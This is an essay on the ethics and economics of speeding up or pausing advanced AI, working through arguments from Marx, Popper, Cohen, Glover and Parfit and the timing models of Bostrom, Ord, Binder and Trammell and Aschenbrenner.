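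*Alignment and succession* replies more directly that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that a human future is the best possible one. A reader objected that the founders of AI companies could claim the same right to protect their businesses. The cases differ because a person who wants to keep living imposes very little risk on others, while the founders' critics accuse them of putting everybody at risk.

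### Marx, Popper and Cohen

Marxists faced the same inference long before anyone applied it to AI. In the preface to *Capital* (1867), Marx wrote that a society cannot leap over the phases of its development or abolish them by law, but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". He thought the direction was fixed, but that people could affect how long the change took and how much it hurt. These aims can conflict, because the quickest route may not be the least painful.

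In the same preface, Marx wrote that he had given so much space to the English factory laws so that other nations could learn from them. Those laws limited working hours and child labor, and so restricted how owners could use their new machines. Marx therefore thought that regulation could ease an unavoidable development, which is nearly the opposite of what accelerationists conclude.

Karl Popper attacked the moral side of the doctrine in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He used the term "moral futurism" for the theory that the right side is the one that is going to win. He argued that whether to adopt the standards of the future is itself a moral decision, and that knowledge of the future cannot settle it. If we knew that slavery was about to return, we could still decide to oppose it. The certainty of its return might make resistance less useful, but it wouldn't make slavery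 right, and resistance might still save some people from it or postpone it.

Marx avoids the issue by using the metaphor of a birth, which most people assume will be welcome. Popper's argument counts against anyone who treats success as the measure of goodness, as the e/acc founders come close to doing. It does not apply to Mechanize's founders, who say separately that automation will be good.

Popper asked why the inevitable should be good. G. A. Cohen, a Canadian philosopher who tried to restate Marxism in rigorous terms, asked why people would bother to strive for it. Likewise, the Marxist writer John Molyneux asks why we need to fight for socialism if Marx proved that it is inevitable.

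The lazy argument, which Cicero reports in *On Fate*, is an ancient version of the problem. It holds that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Accelerationists start from the same kind of premise and conclude that people should work harder, so at least one of the two inferences must be wrong. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered the lazy argument by saying that some events are fated together. Perhaps you will recover because you will call the doctor, in which case it's false that you would have recovered anyway.

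The German philosopher Rudolf Stammler raised the problem again against the Marxists, arguing that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied, much as Chrysippus had, that human action is among the causes of a revolution but not of an eclipse. Plekhanov (1904) also defined scientific socialists as people who are convinced that their ideal will triumph because capitalism is preparing the way for it, not because the ideal is beautiful. He added that they undoubtedly do find it great and beautiful. Their admiration for the ideal, rather than their confidence that it would triumph, made them want to join.

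Cohen gave the best form of this answer in a footnote to *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), which Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) discusses. He wrote that if socialism is inevitable, it is because of what people, "being rational", are bound to do, and not in spite of what they may do. Suppose an army is so much stronger than its enemy that it is certain to win. Its soldiers would be foolish to go home for that reason, because the certainty depends on their staying to fight. In the same way, workers who know that socialism is coming still have every reason to work for it, because it is coming as a result of those reasons.

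This removes the apparent contradiction in calling AI inevitable while working hard to build it. Barnett and his colleagues expect companies and governments to build AI because it will be profitable, so the inevitability they describe, like Cohen's, comes from people's reasons for acting.

But on Cohen's account, workers strive for socialism because they expect it to make them better off, and an observer who knows this predicts from it that they will succeed. It would be circular to give them that prediction as their reason to strive. Likewise, an engineer deciding whether to help build AI can't settle the question with a forecast that engineers will decide to build it.

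Cohen's account also makes inevitability depend on what people believe. If rational governments became convinced that a superintelligent machine would probably kill them, they would have a strong reason not to build one. Borretti argues that China's leaders can understand the danger as well as anybody else, and so may be willing to cooperate. This overlooks the fact that a government may understand the danger and still not trust its rival. But the argument does show that warnings about AI can affect whether it is inevitable, just as repeatedly calling AI inevitable can make it more likely. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) described the second effect as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who think a trend is inescapable stop taking part in decisions about it.

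Cohen later had doubts about his theory of history, according to the Radical Philosophy article *Analytical Marxism*, and he spent the rest of his career on justice and equality. Ellen Meiksins Wood, in the London Review of Books' *Why Not Socialism?*, thinks it is too simple to say that he gave up historical inevitability and was then free to treat socialism as a moral choice. Whatever his reasons for the change, his arguments about justice could still hold if the forecast failed, while someone who had wanted socialism only because it was coming would have no reason left to want it.

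### "If I don't, someone else will"

Cohen's answer works better for an army than for a soldier. The army will win only if enough soldiers fight, but it will probably win without any particular soldier, so each may reasonably ask why he should stay. The corresponding thought among AI developers is that the technology will come whether or not they personally work on it.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, and Derek Parfit took it further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Smilansky (2012) calls these the two seminal discussions of the subject. In one of Glover's examples, a scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons, but says that somebody else will take the job if he refuses (Pomona College, *Making No Difference*, 2019).

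The scientist's excuse has some force. If only consequences matter, we should compare what happens if he takes the job with what happens if he doesn't, and if the weapons are the same either way, his taking it has done no harm. Butterflies and Wheels, in a short essay on the excuse, says that on such a theory an act with a bad consequence is wrong even if someone else would have done it. That isn't right, because an outcome that would have happened anyway is not a consequence of his choice in the relevant sense. Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), states the difficulty more accurately. If an act is wrong only when it makes a difference, this one isn't wrong, even though many such acts together do great harm.

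Often, though, an act does make a difference. Kagan's example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on the order, but one in 25 triggers the next crate, so each purchase leads on average to one more chicken. Refusing can also influence other people. Glover wrote in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) that acts of moral independence help create a climate in which social pressure is weaker. He also discussed spirals, in which each refusal or surrender makes the next one easier. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* gives the example of voting for a losing party to stop its support from declining. Developers who publicly leave a laboratory may start a spiral, though usually nobody can know beforehand.

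Parfit's reply covers cases where one person's act really makes no difference. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can say the victim would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If five companies could jointly prevent a disaster, none of them can excuse itself by pointing to the other four.

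The principle does not apply if the disaster would have happened whatever the companies did together. So inevitability is a better excuse than "someone else will", provided the outcome is inevitable for the whole group and not just for each member. Barnett and his colleagues claim this for humanity as a whole, but only over the long run. The companies could still be jointly responsible for a disaster that happened because the technology arrived before anyone was ready for it.

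At most, then, the excuse makes it permissible to take part, but not a duty. Taliaferro (2017) recognises this when he says that, if nobody can prevent an injury, it may be an "open question" who brings it about. The excuse also weakens the case for joining as much as the case against. Suppose that an engineer's work at Mechanize would bring automation forward by ten days, but there is a 95 per cent chance that somebody equally good would otherwise take the job. By accepting it, he brings automation forward by half a day on average. This greatly reduces both the harm he is responsible for if automation turns out badly and the good he can claim credit for if it turns out well. Whether he is arguing that his work is important or that it is harmless, he has to use the same half day.

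A stronger version of the argument is that if I don't do it, someone worse will. Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with greater zeal. George therefore has a reason to accept, since his reluctance would slow the work. An AI developer who is more careful than his rivals could reason the same way, but his aim would be to make the work safer, which may mean doing it more slowly. If his entry makes his rivals hurry, he may make the work less safe overall.

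Parfit also has a case in which others will do something good anyway. A hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform is just enough to lift them out. Four others are ready to do it without me, and I could instead save ten other people on my own. If I join the rescue, I can say that I helped to save a hundred lives, but ten people will die who would have lived, so I ought to save the ten. Similarly, someone who believes that AI will cure diseases, and that others are bound to build it whatever he does, has a reason to leave it to them and look for something good that nobody else will do.

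## How many lives would a delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). If advanced AI could end disease and old age, an engineer who brought it forward by half a day would save about 85,000 lives. Yudkowsky protested against a similar daily death toll in 1996, and Barnett defended faster AI by pointing to the billions of lives it could save.

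Andreessen drew the harshest conclusion in his manifesto, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths an AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". Both 404 Media and Fortune (2023) quoted the passage. He is making a factual claim about how many people a delay would kill and a moral claim about who would be to blame.

### What the toll assumes

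At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 per cent of the 8.2 billion now alive. Blaming a year's delay for all of these deaths assumes that AI would prevent every one of them, including deaths from war and traffic accidents, and that nothing else would have prevented them.

Gradual adoption of AI's medical discoveries may not reduce the number of deaths caused by a delay. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, and that doctors would need twenty years to put its discoveries fully into use. A one-year delay would then cause an average of about 1.5 million extra deaths a year over those twenty years, or 31 million in all, the same total as if the treatments had worked everywhere from the first day. But if ordinary medicine would have caught up after ten years, the total would fall to about 15 million. The number of deaths therefore depends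 heavily on how quickly medicine would improve without advanced AI, which nobody knows.

The number of lives lost also depends on what people delay. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. The pause letter of 2023, for example, would have left existing systems in use. An accelerationist can answer that a cure for ageing may need the powerful general systems that a pause would hold back. If so, a six-month pause in training would delay the cure, but by the full six months only if training were the bottleneck, rather than laboratory work or clinical trials.

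Even the full death toll does not settle whether to wait. Under Judge Learned Hand's test for precautions, a year's delay is worth the lives lost if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by more than about 0.76 percentage points. For a six-month delay, the threshold is 0.38 points. These thresholds are small, but a delay that made AI no safer would not meet them.

### Is slowing AI a form of killing?

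A murderer intends somebody's death, and an official who slows AI to prevent a disaster does not. Andreessen might reply that people die all the same. But if that is enough for murder, anyone who could fund medical research and spends the money on something else is a murderer too, including most investors.

Some supporters of faster development make a better version of the argument by distinguishing between declining to help and stopping someone else from helping. A man who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies has harmed the patient, and they say a government that forbids companies to develop cures does the same. Opponents reply that nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure, or an agency that refused her a grant, but people do sue a factory whose fumes gave them cancer.

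A government that enforces a pause is more like the gunman than the retired scientist, since it stops people from working. But the surgeon endangers only a patient who has agreed to the operation. If his method might also kill everyone else in the hospital, the police could reasonably stop him, and few people would call them murderers even if the patient died. Fortune similarly asked about the lives that AI might end. Deciding whether a pause is justified requires comparing the two risks, and calling one of them murder does not help with that.

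### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom compared the risks of building superintelligence with the risks of going without it, in a working paper that surprised many people who knew him for his warnings about AI. He argued that building it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive will die within some decades unless something changes.

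Bostrom took a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, and he narrowed it to people who exist now. Such views hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, a person who is never born has lost nothing, so extinction is bad because it kills the people alive at the time, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. The view can give a stranger's life as much weight as one's own, so it is not selfish. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices, and Bostrom left that analysis for future work.

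His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumed that people now have 40 years left on average, rounding the difference between a life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumed that medicine would keep everybody's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

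*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The result depends on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the calculation would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. Bostrom also allowed for a better quality of life afterwards. The table applies his formula to several cases.

| Life expectancy after success | Highest risk at which launching pays | The same, if life is also twice as good |
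|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 45 years | 11% | 56% |

With a gain of five years, most of the acceptable risk comes from the assumption that life would be twice as good, which is very hard to check.

The average also doesn't show who benefits. If a successful launch raised life expectancy to 1,400 years for one person in ten and left it unchanged for the others, the average would be 176 years, and the formula would still allow a risk of 77 per cent. Nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain in lifespan.

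### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after safety researchers have reduced the risk. In Bostrom's second model, a fraction *m₀* of people die each year before the launch, and a much smaller fraction *m₁* die each year after a successful one. He set *m₀* at 1/40 and *m₁* at 1/1,400, to match the two life expectancies. The probability *P* of catastrophe starts at *p₀* and falls at a rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p₀e^(−rt)*. Expected remaining life with a launch at time *t* is

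*E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P)/m₁*

The first part is the life that people have before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the long life that follows. Differentiating shows that *E* is still rising, so that waiting pays, as long as

*rP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁*

On the left is the yearly reduction in the probability of catastrophe. On the right is the chance of dying during the year, multiplied by the chance that an immediate launch would have worked. The small term *m₁* is a credit for the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait, which is worth one part in 1,400 of the prize. Setting the two sides equal gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

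*P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)*

The launch time in Bostrom's appendix follows directly from this.

Suppose that the risk is 50 per cent today and that researchers can cut it by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. In the first year they remove 5 percentage points of risk, while the loss from waiting is about 1.2 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. The yearly gain and loss become equal when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent, after 9.4 years. By then, on the model's assumptions, about a fifth of the people now alive would have died. If the risk started at 20 per cent, the best time to launch would still be when it reached 18.6 per cent, after about eight months.

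Repeating this calculation every year would not delay the launch for ever, as one reader worried it would. The calculation sets a level of risk at which to launch, and the risk gets closer to that level each year.

The speed of safety work has an odd effect. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
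| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Bostrom concluded that long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and researchers reduce it at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and very fast work is soon finished. In the top row, people would accept an even chance of killing everybody because they could not reduce the risk fast enough.

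### The death rate in the model

The constant death rate in Bostrom's timing model doesn't match the daily toll he gives in his introduction. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. That would be about 205 million deaths a year, or 560,000 a day, more than three times his figure of 170,000.

Both numbers can be right for their own uses. People have about 40 years left on average, but most of the deaths will come late in that period, when today's young people are old. Assuming a constant death rate shifts many of those deaths into the next few years. This doesn't affect the go/no-go model, which uses only the average, but it makes a short wait look about three times as deadly as it is.

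The rule for waiting still works if we replace *m₀* with the current death rate of the people alive today. If that rate is 0.76 per cent instead of 2.5, and risk falls by a tenth each year, the risk at which to launch drops from 18.6 per cent to 6.1. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, the wait grows from nine years to twenty. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If their death rate had risen by half by launch, the wait would be about sixteen years.

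The choice of death rate matters more when the risk starts lower. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best delay is eight months at Bostrom's rate and about nine years at the present rate raised by a quarter for ageing. So his finding that the best delay is usually a few years or less depends partly on a death rate that nobody faces yet.

### Impatience and caution

Bostrom made the model more realistic in several steps. He first added a discount rate of 3 per cent a year for people who care less about what happens further in the future. Discounting makes centuries of extra life less attractive, so people wait longer. He then supposed that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which makes them impatient again. Finally, he assumed that each extra year adds a little less value than the one before, so that people become more careful about gambling the years they already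 have. For a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, his formulas give the following:

| Model | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15% |
| And life twice as good afterwards | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And each extra year worth less | 8.4 years | 21% |

The prospect of better lives strengthens the case for an immediate launch only up to a point. With these numbers, even an infinitely good future would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below 34 per cent. At a higher risk it is better to wait, because safety work improves the chance of reaching that future faster than death and impatience reduce its value.

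The adjustment for caution is milder than it looks. Bostrom based its size on health economics studies of lives of ordinary length. He pointed out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and under his adjusted model that bet isn't worth taking either. But it becomes worth taking if heads multiplies the remaining years by a little more than two and a half. By that standard, someone with 40 years left should accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 102 years, and I doubt that many people would.

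### Hurry, then pause

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom divided the wait into two periods. The first lasts until somebody is technically able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The second is a deliberate pause between then and full deployment.

He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In his scenarios the risk falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year before AGI exists. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for some weeks or months, then at 25 per cent for about a year. It then falls at the pre-AGI pace for several years, and after that by only 2 per cent a year.

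The rule for waiting gives a launch point for each stage, the level of risk below which further waiting is no longer worthwhile. These figures use the simple version of the rule, which leaves out discounting and improvements in quality of life.

| Stage of the pause | Yearly fall in risk | Launch point at Bostrom's death rate | Launch point at the present death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks or months | 70% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
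| About the next year | 25% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Several years after that | 5% | 32% | 12% |
| Afterwards | 2% | 54% | 25% |

Suppose the first stage lasts three months, the second lasts a year, and the risk is 20 per cent when AGI arrives. After fifteen months the risk has fallen to 11 per cent, and people should launch at either death rate, because the risk falls too slowly in the third stage to justify waiting. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it falls to 28 per cent in the same time. People should then launch at Bostrom's death rate, but at the present rate they should wait through the slower years as well.

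When Bostrom also let people shorten the first period, he found that in many scenarios they should. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning people should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully. On his assumptions, an extra year before AGI makes the system only slightly safer, while the first months of a pause after AGI make it much safer.

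The case for "swift" depends heavily on the death rate. If the risk at launch will be 11 per cent, an extra year of preparation that reduces the risk by a tenth would cut it by about 1.1 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, the loss from deaths during that year is 2.2 points, so it is better to hurry. At the present rate the loss is 0.6 points, so it is better to take the year. Even at the present rate, hurrying is better if life after AGI will be twice as good and people discount the future at 3 per cent. But then the main reason for speed is that everybody gets a better life sooner, much more than that fewer people die in the meantime.

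The case for "slow" depends on a developer being able to pause. Bostrom wrote that it was unclear which developer was ahead and that any lead was a few months. A company with a two-month lead cannot take a fifteen-month pause unless its rivals pause too. If they don't, hurrying to the harbour gives up years of preparation without securing the pause that was meant to replace them. Bostrom also listed many ways a badly run pause could do harm.

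He also considered a version with tests, in which people do not know whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or something in between. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. They should launch sooner if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which is more sensible than fixing a date in advance. However, such tests would not reliably distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20, and they are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

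### The old, the young and other medicine

Older people have less reason to wait. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly risk of death is already about as low as Bostrom expects it to be after a successful launch. Waiting another year therefore takes almost nothing off her expected lifespan, so any improvement in safety is worth the wait. If an 80-year-old has a 6 per cent chance of dying in the next year, and the risk from launching is falling by a tenth a year, he should want a launch as soon as that risk is below 36 per cent.

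Bostrom acknowledged this conflict. He added that the sick, the poor and the miserable also have less to lose, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. One might answer that someone who dies at 85 has had a full life and has less claim to more years than a child has to reach 20. Bostrom thinks people believe this mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cited a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

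If medicine could extend lives without superintelligence, everyone could reasonably wait longer for it. Bostrom's example was a treatment that cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. People might then sensibly wait 50 years for a launch, with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring now. He did not estimate how likely such a treatment is. Several readers thought this was the main gap in the paper, because a treatment like that could change his answer more than most of the factors he modelled in detail. He replied that longevity medicine had progressed slowly so far. He also said that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to have any pause as late as possible.

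### Consent and children

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the accelerationism he found in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". He noted that under some settings of the model, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95 per cent risk of disaster. Häggström had learned much of what he thinks about AI risk from Bostrom's earlier work.

Häggström's most serious objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He admits that requiring everybody on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint online that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but somebody else can still work out the odds to help him decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a patient risks only his own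 life, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence would risk the lives of the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old together, and the model's results favour opposite choices for them.

Häggström also objected that the model measures well-being and ignores most of what people want. He guessed, without survey evidence, that ordinary people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Other readers mentioned people who want their children to outlive them, or want humanity to continue. Bostrom had argued in the paper that old people who want to wait for their grandchildren's sake are roughly balanced by young people who want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. He conceded online that the wish for humanity to continue would need an analysis he had not done.

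Even a weak wish of this kind makes a large difference. A reader who rebuilt the model supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this would extend the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cut the risk at launch by about two-thirds, from 18.6 per cent to 6.3 per cent.

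Another reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could equally stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. A plan that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would yield an average of 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. The go/no-go model therefore accepts the plan, although almost everybody would find it monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody is worse still, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

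Bostrom answered that the go/no-go model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even when the numbers match, and that choosing victims by lottery leaves the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives. These are good reasons not to read the result as advice. They also apply to his later models, which still use averages and treat a death as the same loss whatever its cause.

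The models also treat immediate death as the worst possible outcome. Some readers thought this too optimistic, because a few people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in servitude. If a bad launch can be worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower at every step, however many years a good launch would add to people's lives.

### What the paper supports

One supporter of faster AI reacted more favorably, writing that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including the parents of those arguing for it. He objected to giving possible future people so much weight that everybody now alive barely counts. He also argued that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and pointed to falling birth rates as evidence. A critic replied that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years,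 and that almost any politician would call the end of humanity a catastrophe even if everyone alive lived out a happy life. Both may be right, since people can care less about future generations than about their own families and still care whether there are any.

Häggström accused Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which somebody makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Bostrom had stated the modest claim. He wrote that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he told readers online that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, though he thought it might be part of a better view. But when another reader predicted that people would quote the paper in the bolder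 way, he agreed that this was plausible. The line about surgery is easy to quote that way because it doesn't mention that it depends on counting only the people alive today.

His results are therefore most useful to someone who already holds that view and thinks the other assumptions are about right. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if people who do not yet exist also count. The supporter who accused the pause's advocates of ignoring the living admitted that his own case for speed depends largely on the risk being low, though the go/no-go model would support a less cautious position.

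## Does the case for speed survive when future generations and other risks count?

Bostrom's 2026 paper counted only people alive today. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) examined what the impersonal view, which also counts future people, implies about speed. It made the loss from delay look vastly larger than 170,000 deaths a day, but argued that this loss hardly matters.

### Lives lost per second

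Bostrom supposed that people will eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. Engineers might surround each star with computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could support

*10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸*

simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom put at about 10²⁹ a second. (Dividing by the 3.2 billion seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸.) For readers who doubt that simulated lives count, he also assumed ten billion biological people around each star. Each second of delay then costs more than ten trillion lives.

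On these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, provided that the lives are worth living and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. Bostrom called this an apparent argument for the greatest possible urgency, and then compared the loss from settling late with the loss from never settling. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could delay settlement by years or decades. If the settled era lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of its value. Cutting the risk of losing the whole era by one percentage point saves a hundredth of its value, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".

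The number of lives per second cancels out of this comparison, because a larger future increases the losses from delay and from extinction by the same factor. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should concentrate on reducing existential risk. Later writers mostly took up that conclusion. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they typically use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from failed expansion, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

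Bostrom reached a different answer for person-affecting utilitarians. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, these utilitarians should treat extinction as a disaster on the scale of poverty or disease. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance that some of us will live that long below 1 per cent, so for them speed is important too. He followed up that case in his 2026 models.

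Bostrom's ranking of safety far above speed depends much more on the billion years than on the number of stars. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Summary*, which condenses a paper called *High risk, low reward*, objects that if humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, it will probably not last long enough to enjoy much of that future, however carefully it gets through this century. For example, with a risk of 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to complete about four more. Cutting this century's risk to 19 per cent adds five years to that expectation, not ten million. So Bostrom's ranking requires the danger to fall close to zero after some period.

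### Ord's two endings

Bostrom's comparison also assumes that the lifetime of the stars determines when humanity ends. In that case, reaching the good part of the future a year sooner adds a year of it. The philosopher Toby Ord questioned this assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He plots the quality of human life over time and treats the area under the curve as the value of our future, a method he also uses in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He then imagines a burst of progress, after which everything happens a year earlier than it otherwise would.

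If humanity ends on a fixed date, a burst of progress that puts it a year ahead replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality. If progress itself brings about the end, for example because somebody is bound to discover a weapon that kills everyone, the end also comes a year earlier. People then lose a year at today's quality and gain nothing in exchange. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the later tracks play sooner but the listener hears one fewer.

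Ord does not say which ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. Suppose there is a probability *p* that humanity's end moves with progress, and that the final year would be equally good in either case. The expected gain from advancing everything by a year is then

*(1 − p) × value of the final year − value of a year now*

If the final year would be ten times as good as this one, speed is worthwhile unless *p* is above 90 per cent. If it would be twice as good, speed is worthwhile only when *p* is below 50 per cent. An accelerationist who expects a very good future can therefore accept a fairly high chance that progress will end it. But speed gains them at most one very good year, so a small change in risk still matters more if the future is long.

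Ord thinks economists have mostly missed this problem because their models often let progress continue forever. In such models, advancing progress brings gains with no loss at the end, which he finds uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme. Many models also discount later welfare, so a loss at the end barely counts. An argument for speed that depends on this discounting applies only to people who care little about those living at the end.

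His argument is about speeding up all progress equally. Speeding up vaccines relative to weapons, a form of differential technological development, might lengthen the curve instead of shifting it. Progress might also lengthen the curve by protecting people from natural disasters, but this gives little reason to hurry, because researchers have estimated the natural risk of human extinction at less than one in 870,000 a year.

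### Waiting is dangerous too

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are more serious possibilities. If a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from them, each year without it adds to the chance that humanity will not survive to build it. Writers on existential risk call this kind of danger state risk, because it lasts as long as the world stays in a vulnerable state. Launching a superintelligence would add a transition risk, which people face once.

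In 2021 Binder set the two against each other in a very small model, which Bostrom summarises in his 2026 paper. Let *b* be the background risk each year and *P* the chance that a launch goes fatally wrong. If people launch after *t* years, the chance that humanity survives both dangers is

*e^(−bt) × (1 − P)*

Each year of waiting multiplies the first part by slightly less than one, and safety work raises the second. The best moment to launch comes when the chance of success is rising by the same percentage each year as background risk takes away. If safety work cuts *P* at a rate *r*, that happens when

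*P = b/(b + r)*

This is nearly the same as Bostrom's rule for people alive today, with extinction in place of ordinary death. The table assumes that *P* starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60 years | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 17 years | 8.7% |

With a background risk of 0.1 per cent, people who care only about humanity's survival should wait four times the nine years that Bostrom's model gave for people alive today. They should still launch a superintelligence eventually, because a constant danger would destroy humanity sooner or later. The model assumes that a successful launch removes all other risks for good, and that safety researchers can keep up the same pace for decades. If a superintelligence removed only some of the danger, the case for launching would be weaker.

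The model also implies a conflict of interest between governments and everyone else. A government that puts its own chance of destruction in a war at 1 per cent a year would launch when the risk from launching had fallen to 8.7 per cent, although humanity would do better to wait until it was below 1 per cent. Safety research that cut the risk from 12 per cent to 8 could therefore make humanity less safe, because such a government might launch at once instead of waiting for the risk to fall further.

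### Passing through danger quickly

The economist Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner make a broader case for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They argue that people who want humanity to survive should usually welcome faster technological progress as a whole, even if new technologies are dangerous.

In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Humanity passes through each level once, so

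*cumulative risk = sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)*

*chance of survival = exp(−cumulative risk)*

Faster progress means fewer years at each level of technology. If advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough, this lowers the probability of catastrophe. If it never does, the yearly risks add up without limit and catastrophe is certain at any speed. In this model, stopping is the worst choice because people would face today's risk for ever. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years and no chance of lasting indefinitely.

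This gives no reason to expect that risk will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to buy safety. They assume that yearly risk rises with technology if people make no sacrifices, and that people could lower it by putting all the gains from new technology into safety. While people are poor, they value an extra dollar of consumption highly and accept the danger. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less and their lives become more valuable, so they spend more on safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve. We would then be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to pay for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change a "pivot to safety".

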